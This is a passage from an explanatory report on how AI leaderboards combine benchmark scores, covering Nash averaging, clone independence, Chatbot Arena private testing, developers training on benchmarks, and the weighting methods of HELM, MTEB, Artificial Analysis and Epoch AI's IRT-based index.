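A copy of benchmark 5 gives the second player no new option, so the equilibrium splits its weight between the original and the copy, and every model keeps its score. An operator can therefore include every available benchmark without worrying about overlap. Balduzzi and colleagues consider this the method's main attraction.

With the raw percentages in the first section's table, the second player always chooses benchmark 7, because every model scores lowest there. The other six benchmarks get no weight, and the models rank A, B, C, with scores of 60, 30 and 20. Adding an almost impossible benchmark, on which no model scores above 1%, would move all the weight to that one. One hard benchmark could therefore influence the ranking very easily, even though the method was designed to resist redundant benchmarks.

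For their own test, Balduzzi and colleagues first rescaled each benchmark's scores to run from 0 to 1. This avoids the problem with hard benchmarks but, as described earlier, makes the result depend on which models are listed. On the same table, the weights become 47.5% for benchmarks 1 to 4 together, 24.8% for 5 and 6 together, and 27.7% for benchmark 7. All three models then tie at 0.475.

Ties at the top are common under this rule, because all the models that the first player uses in equilibrium must have equal scores. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players of 54 Atari games, including a human baseline, and found that the human tied with the best programs. They concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans and that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs. But such a tie is weak evidence that the human and the best programs were about equally good.

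They also acknowledge that the weights depend on the models tested, that the user has no control over them, and that the method takes an adversarial view of evaluation. The equilibrium can also jump after a tiny change in the scores, so the guarantee for exact copies does not extend to near-copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge models on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data on others. It also objects to the aim of making copies irrelevant, because an operator then can't use copies to give an important task more weight. In the first section's table, benchmarks 1 to 4 have identical scores but could be separate tests that happen to agree, and a reader might then want all four to count.

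Later papers also use game theory, but with different games. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that Elo ratings are sensitive to redundant data, whether or not it was added deliberately, and propose a three-player game instead. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery, in more general form, of an existing voting method called maximal lotteries. The paper proposes a successor that applies to a wider class of games and is still unaffected by copies.

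### Choosing the rivals

Control by adding or deleting candidates requires no change to the benchmarks. As shown earlier, deleting A changes the Borda leader from B to C, so a company that owned both A and C could put C first by withdrawing A.

Adding a model can work even better. Suppose the developer of C also submits C2, a slightly worse version that ranks immediately below C on every benchmark.

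| Benchmarks | Order with C2 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | C, C2, B, A |
| 5 and 6 | B, A, C, C2 |
| 7 | A, B, C, C2 |

C now has 15 Borda points, B has 12, C2 has 8 and A has 7. C was one point behind B and is now three ahead, because it gains seven points by beating C2 on all seven benchmarks, while B gains only three. Each slightly worse copy of a model improves the model's score relative to a rival by one point for every benchmark on which the model beats that rival. With enough copies, a model can overtake any rival that it beats on even one benchmark. Model A, which has only 4 Borda points in the original table, would need six such copies to come first.

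In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition to exclude this, called independence of clones. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anybody else between them. Under the condition, adding or removing a clone should not change whether the winner comes from the group or, if the winner comes from outside it, which candidate wins. Kemeny's rule and the Borda count both fail this condition. The arithmetic mean meets it on a leaderboard, because no model's score depends on another's. Choosing the winner by pairwise majority also meets it, as long as there is a Condorcet winner.

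In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same average result. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average, because B beats C, and lowers A's, because C beats A, so B appears to be the best. Nash averaging splits C's weight between the two copies and leaves all the models tied.

### Submitting the same model more than once

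These definitions assume that the results are exact. When they contain chance, a developer can gain from copies even under a rule that meets Tideman's condition, because each copy is another chance to be lucky. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. Its users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength R and

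probability that A beats B = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only one version's score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

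To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. One got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so a gap this size is expected from chance. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

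If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical models would be expected to score about two standard errors, or roughly 20 points, too high by luck alone. This gain should disappear if the site starts counting votes afresh when the model becomes public. A gain from picking a better version would last, and it is harder to object to. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect for versions that differ in quality, but their figures conflict. In one place the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another it gives about 50 points from testing 20, although testing more versions can only increase the expected maximum.

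A developer can benefit from submitting extra copies of a model even without private tests. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study the case where every submission is public and voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. An extra copy gives the developer another random draw, which always helps, and gives every model a new opponent, which may help or hurt. They prove that the effect of the new opponent shrinks as the number of votes grows. With enough models and votes, a developer benefits from adding another copy if the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first on a ranking the developer cares about.

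In the simplest example, n developers each have one model, and all the models are equally good. If one developer submits k copies of its model, its chance of having the top-ranked model is k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, submitting five copies instead of one raises that chance from 10% to 36%.

They also ran simulations based on the leaderboard of January 1, 2026, treating the published ratings as the true ones. Some models rose seven places or more when a single extra copy of them was added. Gains were larger on the specialised rankings with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models. Models with many rivals close to them in rating gained the most. Such close ratings are common near the top, where the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of contests.

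Their proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. The site then caps each model's rating at the lowest rating among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 2 gets a higher rating, the site lowers it to copy 1's, so the developer's best result is always copy 1's rating, just as if it had submitted only that copy. The site does not need to detect which models are copies.

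The protection against copies is approximate, but it holds whatever order the developers submit. A dishonest order can still make the leaderboard less accurate. If only a company's open model could win a category, the company might prefer to rank it above a better closed model, so that an unlucky rating for the closed model wouldn't lower the open one's rating. Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring the developer's order whenever the votes clearly separate two models. The same approach could presumably work for benchmark scores, where copies would also benefit from chance.

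Chance inflates the leader's score even if every developer submits only one model and behaves honestly, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation at 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks.

A developer can also submit different versions of a model to different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Every aggregation rule would combine such scores as if they came from a single model.

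### Training on the benchmarks

The third route is to train a model on a benchmark's own questions, which moves it up that benchmark's ranking without changing the other models' scores. In their study of benchmark rigging, Gordienko and colleagues show that for ordinal rules this is mathematically the same as shift bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to move one candidate up their ballots without changing the order of the others. The price is all or nothing, because training on a benchmark costs the same however far the model climbs.

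Under the arithmetic mean, a developer's best strategy is to train on the benchmarks where its model has the most room to improve, until the model's total passes the leader's. In the first section's table, C trails A by 36 points in total and scores 20 on benchmark 7. Raising that score to 57 would put C first.

Under the Borda count, training on one benchmark takes points away from some rivals but not others, so a developer seeking the cheapest set of benchmarks has to consider all its rivals at once. Gordienko and colleagues use the problem's correspondence with shift bribery to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a developer can reach first place within a given budget. The result also holds for mean win rate, and it remains true even if every benchmark costs the same.

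This result gives a leaderboard little practical protection because, as with Kemeny's rule, it concerns the worst case, and real collections are small. With 24 tasks there are about 17 million possible selections, which a computer can check one by one. For larger collections, standard integer-programming software can find the smallest selection, and Gordienko and colleagues used it to compute exact answers for every model in their data. A fast approximate method never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of benchmarks plus one. A developer who wants first place doesn't need to find the smallest selection anyway, since training on every benchmark works without any calculation.

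The more useful result from Gordienko and colleagues is the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train each model on for it to reach first place. They computed this for 22 models from HELM on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and for 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the medians over all models.

| Rule | MMLU, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
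|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the median and pairwise majority, coming first on half the tasks, rounded up, is always enough for a model to top the ranking, because no other model can then beat it on most tasks. Half is 29 tasks on MMLU and 12 on BIG-Bench Hard, and under pairwise majority the typical model needs that many on both.

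Mean win rate has no such limit. Suppose a model wins half of its comparisons on every task, and the leader wins 95%. With many models on the leaderboard, training on a task raises the model's win rate there to about 100% and barely affects the leader's. To reach an average of 95% over 24 tasks, the model has to train on 22 of them, which matches the published median.

These medians describe an average model, but a developer close to first place is more likely to be tempted. The rules differ less there:

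| Rule | MMLU models that need at most 5 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard models that need at most 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3 of 22 | 0.98% |
| Median score | 2 of 22 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 1 of 22 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 1 of 22 | 0.49% |

On MMLU, the single model in the last two rows must be the current leader, which needs no training. On BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority appears slightly harder to exploit than mean win rate, though the margins of error overlap. The case for mean win rate is therefore weaker among the strongest models than the medians suggest. Mean win rate is also much easier than pairwise majority to influence by adding near-copies, so an operator who adopts it to discourage training on the benchmarks makes that kind of manipulation easier.

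The calculation assumes that a model scores 100% on every task it trains on and that its other scores stay the same. Gordienko and colleagues call this deliberately favourable to the developer, since in practice leaked questions may raise a score only partly and can harm performance on other tasks. The assumption also affects the comparison between rules, because every extra point counts under the mean, while an ordinal rule only needs the model to come first on a task. If 90% is already the top score, raising it to 100% changes nothing under an ordinal rule. If training raised scores by less, the developer would have to train on more tasks under the mean, and the mean's disadvantage would shrink.

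The number of tasks a developer must train on may also be a poor measure of how hard it is to manipulate the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues argue that training on more datasets is more expensive and easier to detect. That makes sense for benchmarks from different sources, but the 57 subjects of MMLU come as one collection. A developer prepared to train on 16 of them would have little reason not to train on all 57.

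Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is difficult to know how often they do any of this. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and that the partners kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. It also reports that they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the benchmark. This shows that OpenAI had a conflict of interest and an opportunity to train on the benchmark, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did so.

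Training on data similar to a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score even if none of the questions leaked. Singh and colleagues varied the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture. Raising it from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its performance on other tasks little. They also estimate that access to this data was uneven, with Google and OpenAI receiving 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

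*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of such behaviour across the industry. It estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that AI companies had apparently optimised for and from ten that they had not. If companies had been inflating their results, their models should look better on the first set, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and the paper notes that its method could not measure the effect of optimisation directly.

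## How leaderboards in use combine benchmarks

Four widely used leaderboards that span many benchmarks are HELM, MTEB, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index. None uses Kemeny's rule. HELM and MTEB have counted wins, Artificial Analysis takes a weighted mean, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates each model's ability with item response theory (IRT), a statistical model from educational testing.

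### Counting wins at HELM and MTEB

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM in November 2022 and a smaller version, HELM Lite, about a year later. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues explain why they did not average scores across its ten scenarios. Some scenarios use accuracy, others use F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, and translation uses a similar measure called BLEU-4. The researchers grant that an average is easy to understand and means something on its own, but call averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". They chose mean win rate because it makes sense whatever the units, though they note that a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list.

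With 31 models tested, moving up one place on one scenario adds 1/(30 × 10), or 0.33 percentage points, to a model's win rate, whatever the gap in scores. GPT-4 came first overall. The post names the best model on six of the scenarios. GPT-4 leads only one of these, a set of legal questions, and a different model leads each of the other five. The Borda count tends to favor models like this, which rank near the top on almost every scenario.

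HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard from 2025, ranks by mean score instead, and Stanford CRFM also reports mean scores for HELM Arabic. A model's score no longer depends on which other models are listed, but each scenario's scale now affects how much it counts, and the leaderboard loses the protection that mean win rate offered against training on a few benchmarks. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, so another change of rule seems unlikely.

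MTEB, which compares models that turn text into lists of numbers, ranks them by Borda count, with each task as a voter. Borda count suits tasks that use different metrics for the same reason that mean win rate suited HELM Lite, and it has the same drawback. It also rewards developers for submitting near-copies of a model.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis is a company that runs its own tests of language models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its index, from November 2026, as a weighted mean of nine evaluations in four categories, with each category worth 25%.

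| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | 15% |
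| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

A 10-point lead on FrontierCode therefore adds 1.5 points to the total, while the same lead on GDP.pdf adds 0.5. These differences matter because the leaders are close together. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, GPT-6 Astra had 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol had 55. Under version 4.3, a month or so earlier, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra led by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, so this lead added 0.7 points. Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. More weight on Terminal-Bench, or on the other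 two benchmarks, would have broken the tie.

Artificial Analysis chooses its weights partly to reflect how important each skill is and partly to give developers less opportunity to train on the questions. For the second reason, it has shifted weight towards tests with private questions or answers. Their share of the total weight rose from 40% in version 4.2 to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0.

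How an evaluation is scored can matter as much as its official weight. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index uses 40, leaving out 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. If two models both solve all 30, the gap between their scores is 70/40 = 1.75 times as large on the remaining 40 as on the full set. For those models, a 10% weight on the 40 problems has the same effect as a 17.5% weight on the full set.

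For AutomationBench-AA, the index uses the share of objectives a model completes, with zero for any task on which it breaks a safety rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this measure, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 66.7%. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of workflows a model completes in full. Astra scored 41.6% on that measure, and the closest rival mentioned in the announcement, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 32.1%. GDP.pdf also uses all-or-nothing marking. An answer has to meet about 13 criteria on average and scores zero if it fails any of them.

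### Why one rating is frozen

On eight of the nine evaluations, a model's score does not depend on its rivals. The exception is AA-Briefcase, whose tasks produce reports and spreadsheets with no single right answer, so language models act as judges and compare the work of two models at a time. Artificial Analysis fits ratings to these comparisons with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that also accounts for each judge's reliability. It then combines these ratings with the results of a pass-or-fail checklist into one Elo rating, with GPT-5.5 on its medium setting fixed at 1,000.

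These ratings change when models join because they are all fitted together. Suppose model Y wins 60% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, which gives it a rating of about 1,070. Then model Z joins and wins half of its comparisons with each of them. No ratings can match all three results, since Z cannot be level with two models 70 points apart. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, the best fit puts Z at about 1,023 and lowers Y by about 24 points, to 1,047, even though Y's answers have not changed.

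To stop such movements from changing published totals, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index. It converts the frozen rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula

(Elo − 500) / 2000,

cutting off anything outside that range. GPT-5.5 gets 0.25, and Y's loss of 24 points would have cost it about 0.2 points in the total.

Once a model's rating is frozen, later entrants can't change it, but it still depends on which rivals were there when the model joined. Two models that did equally good work could keep different ratings because one joined a month earlier. The effect on the ranking should usually be small, because it takes an error of 133 Elo points to move the total by one point. However, the top two models in October were only one point apart.

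The live Elo ratings on the website keep changing. Raschka (2026), who copies the index into an online gallery of model designs, warns that a total rebuilt from the published scores can therefore differ from the official one. In a snapshot from November 2, days after version 5.0 launched, the two totals were close for at least one model, Mistral Large 4. Its category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 average 26.05, and its official total was 26.0.

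### The same rule with new tests

Artificial Analysis issued eight numbered versions of the index between June and November 2026. All of them are weighted means, so comparing them shows how much scores and ranks can change while the type of rule stays the same.

On June 16, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index. The update replaced three evaluations with newer versions, removed IFBench, which no longer separated the best models, and gave more weight to tasks that models carry out as agents. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores from nine days before the release.

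| Model | June 7 | June 16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro went from two points above DeepSeek V4 Pro to two points below it, and MiniMax M3 lost its three-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was four points behind the leader before the change and ten points behind after it. The earlier list does not give each model's reasoning setting, so different settings could explain part of these shifts.

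First place can change too. According to the news site Aigazine, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first under version 3.0 with 73 points each, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 70. Version 4.0, released in January 2026, replaced three evaluations with new ones and changed the weights. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 then led with 50, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48.

Even regrading the same answers changes scores somewhat. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of the evaluations and updated the tasks in a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nearly the gap between first and third place in October.

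Readers can easily mistake such changes for changes in the models themselves. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 points in August and 51 in September. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, rebalanced the weights and removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had saturated. Version 4.3 then replaced two more evaluations without changing any weights. At the launch of version 5.0, the company reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, had widened from 3 points to 12. If both figures compare the same two models, the new tests and weights account for the whole increase.

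Operators have to replace saturated tests, so they can't avoid these breaks by leaving the index unchanged. They could in principle rerun every old model on the new tests, but that is expensive. Of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis, only 15 had a total under version 5.0 in early November. The website Globaia, which had used the index to chart progress since 2023, stopped using it for that reason and switched to Epoch AI's method.

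Artificial Analysis publishes a second aggregate, the Progress Index, which it launched with version 5.0 to track models over time on one continuous scale. Its *AI Trends* page describes the index as an IRT estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The page uses the Progress Index to chart progress and falling prices, and the Intelligence Index to compare the current leaders. This division is sensible because a weighted mean needs a score from every model on every test, which is feasible for a few dozen current models, while IRT can compare models that have few tests in common.

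### How item response theory works

Test designers developed IRT to compare students who had taken different exams. The version that most concerns leaderboards gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a discrimination a. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As ability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and the discrimination, also called the slope, is how steep that curve is in the middle. Solving the formula for ability gives

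θ = d + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a,

where s is the score.

Suppose benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and we want to place benchmark 2 and four models on the same scale.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Mean of its scores | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 88% | 50% | 69% | 160 |
| W | 73% | 27% | 50% | 150 |
| X | 80% | – | 80% | 154 |
| Y | – | 40% | 40% | 156 |

We start with the models that have scores on both benchmarks. W scored 73% on benchmark 1, so we estimate its ability at 140 + ln(0.73/0.27)/0.1, or about 150. V scored 88%, which gives an ability of about 160.

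Next we find the slope of benchmark 2. The log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), is 1.0 higher for V than for W on both benchmarks, so the two slopes are equal. If V had scored 73% on benchmark 2 instead of 50%, the difference there would have been 2.0, and benchmark 2 would have been twice as steep as benchmark 1.

V scored exactly 50% on benchmark 2, so the benchmark's difficulty equals V's ability, 160. W's score of 27% gives the same difficulty. We can now place the two models that took only one test, X at 154 and Y at 156. Y ranks above X, although it scored 40% and X scored 80%, because Y's test was much harder. Averaging each model's available scores would put X first and Y last.

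Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that make the actual scores most plausible. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so somebody has to set them. We did that here by giving benchmark 1 a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Globaia's chart, which uses the same method, runs from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Readers can use a scale this long to compare leaders from different years. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and that no later model had led for much more than three months.

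Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| Ability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore better distinguishes models near its difficulty level, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

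The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average of these values as its best estimate, with an interval that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The two models that fix the scale have no interval, so the uncertainty of every other model is relative to them.

### Which benchmarks count most

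Epoch AI does not set weights by hand, but the method produces them. In the standard form of IRT, where each answer is right or wrong, the best estimate of a model's ability is the value at which

sum of a × actual score = sum of a × expected score,

with both sums over the benchmarks the model took (if they have equally many questions). The right-hand side rises with ability. So if two models took the same benchmarks, the one with the larger sum on the left gets the higher ability. Among such models, IRT ranks by a weighted mean of the scores, with the slopes as weights.

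About the same is true of the ECI, except that noisy benchmarks count for less. Epoch AI estimates how far scores on each benchmark scatter around the curve, and a benchmark's weight is roughly its slope divided by the square of that scatter. Suppose two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, are equally noisy. Model P scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, and model Q scores 48% and 59%. The arithmetic mean ties them at 53.5%. IRT gives Q about 146.8 and P about 145.6, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope.

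The benchmarks' difficulties cancel out in this comparison. Epoch AI explains that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability, but when models took the same tests, how much a point counts depends mainly on the benchmark's slope and noise. Difficulty matters when the models took different tests, as X and Y did.

An earlier version of the index, described in the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the curves by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between actual and expected scores. Under that method, a point also counts for less near either end of the curve, and at 95% it has about a fifth of the influence it has at 50%. The present version assumes that scores scatter less near 0% and 100%, which roughly cancels the effect. The change alters every benchmark's weight, though few readers would notice it.

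A benchmark gets a steep slope if its scores rise quickly with the ability estimated from all the benchmarks. If its results have little to do with the others, its slope will be shallow or its scatter large, and it will count for little. That is reasonable for an unreliable benchmark, but it would also happen to a good test of an unusual skill. In a collection of twenty coding tests and one legal test, the estimated ability would be close to coding ability, and the method would treat much of the legal result as noise. Near-copies of a benchmark therefore influence an IRT ranking in two ways, because each copy counts and together they shift the ability scale towards what they measure. Epoch AI tries to collect diverse benchmarks, and acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

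### Missing scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the table is empty. IRT is fitted to the existing scores without guessing the missing ones, and models tested on several benchmarks connect the rest, as V and W did above.

This works only if a model has some informative results. A score of 0% shows that a model is far below a benchmark's level but not how far, and 100% has the same problem at the other end. The ECI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. New benchmarks are hard to place for a similar reason. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the benchmark's difficulty can only be estimated roughly, and according to the paper, its estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

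A more serious problem is that scores may not be missing at random. IRT treats a missing result as if the model would have done about as well as its other results suggest. If a developer publishes only its model's unusually good results, the estimate of the model's ability will be too high. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and tries to reduce it by running its own evaluations and by taking results from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike, but the risk remains for scores that come only from developers.

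The ECI also leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis had the same problem with AA-Briefcase and solved it by choosing 500 and 2,500 as the ends of the scale. This choice is another weighting decision, because it affects how much the evaluation counts.

### One number for ability

The formula gives each model a single ability, so a model expected to beat another on one benchmark is expected to beat it on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that this is "of course not the case" but assumes it for simplicity. Under this assumption, the estimated abilities, difficulties and slopes explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores (R²) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

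Some of the errors were systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, several Claude models did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. According to the paper, this is weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. A user who needs one of these skills would learn more from the relevant benchmark than from the index.

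The single number still seems to capture something real. The paper compared it with the time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR measures, which express how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. The estimated ability predicted the logarithm of this time with an R² of 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few.

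Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. The separate indices show some of the differences between subjects while keeping the overall ranking.

### New data and old estimates

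Epoch AI fits all results jointly, so new results can change the scores of models whose own data have not changed. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight, but they can reverse the order of two models with close scores, especially if the models have few benchmarks in common.

In the earlier example, Y was two points ahead of X. Suppose a new model, U, scores 73% on benchmark 1 and 45% on benchmark 2. The results from V and W put benchmark 2 about 20 points above benchmark 1 in difficulty, but U's results put it only 12 points above. If we keep the slopes unchanged and average the three estimates, the difficulty of benchmark 2 falls from 160 to about 157.3. This lowers Y's estimated ability to 153.2, while X's stays at 153.9, so X is now ahead.

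The ECI therefore violates the variable-candidate version of IIA, as the Borda count does, but for a different reason. U's results are evidence about how hard benchmark 2 is, which we need to know to compare X with Y. Near-copies of one model would be a problem here too, because the fit would count each of them as independent evidence.

An operator could instead freeze the ability estimates of old models and use them to place new benchmarks. In a blog post, the hobbyist datamager describes an index built this way from the published scores of Artificial Analysis. By design, new tests never change an old model's score, so early mistakes stay in the scale. If the first estimate of a model was too high because the model had only a few results, part of that error would affect every benchmark placed with its help, whereas a joint fit can correct the estimate when better data arrive.

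## How benchmarks differ from voters

So far, this report has assumed that benchmarks can be treated as voters. The theorems hold for any set of rankings, but the reasons for accepting the theorems' conditions often come from elections and may not apply to benchmarks.

### One benchmark, one vote

Citizens have an equal claim to influence an election, so voting theory normally requires a rule to treat all voters alike. Benchmarks have no such claim. People choose which ones to build and which to include, so giving every benchmark one vote is a choice of weights that the organiser has to defend like any other.

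The organiser must also decide what counts as one benchmark. Suppose a leaderboard combines MMLU with twelve other tests. If MMLU counts once, it has 1 of 13 votes, or 8%. If each of its 57 subjects counts separately, it has 57 of 69 votes, or 83%.

This weakens the results that assume equal treatment, such as Young's argument for scoring rules and the argument for the unweighted mean. Arrow's theorem doesn't assume equal treatment, so it still applies when benchmarks have unequal weights. A weighted majority can still fail to produce a ranking if no benchmark has more than half the weight.

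### When a small gap counts as a full win

An election takes each ballot as given, but a benchmark score is an estimate that would have been slightly different with another sample of questions.

Suppose each benchmark in the first section's table has 200 questions, and the scores there are the models' true accuracies on such questions. C leads B by 82 to 80 on each of benchmarks 1 to 4. If we drew new questions and the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the gap would have a standard error of about 3.9 points. B would therefore come out ahead on any one of these benchmarks about 30% of the time, and an ordinal rule would count each such result as a full win for B.

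C beats B by only 4 benchmarks to 3, so one such reversal is usually enough to change the majority. With noise on all seven benchmarks, C would beat B by majority in only about 34% of repeats, even though C is truly better on four. The mean is steadier here. It would keep B ahead of C in about 86% of repeats and A ahead of B in about 98%, because a gap of a point or two has little effect on the total, whichever model it favors. Longer tests reduce the problem. With 5,000 questions per benchmark, B has a less than 1% chance of overtaking C on each of the first four.

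An organiser could instead count any gap within the margin of error as a tie. LMArena does something similar with its final ratings, showing two models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, according to *Pluralistic Leaderboards*. Such ties are not transitive, since B can tie with both A and C while C is ahead of A by more than the margin. Allowing ties also doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem, because rankings without ties can still occur.

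### Benchmarks that share their errors

The statistical case for Kemeny's rule assumes that benchmarks err independently, just as Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem is that if each voter is more likely than not to judge a fact correctly, independently of the others, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

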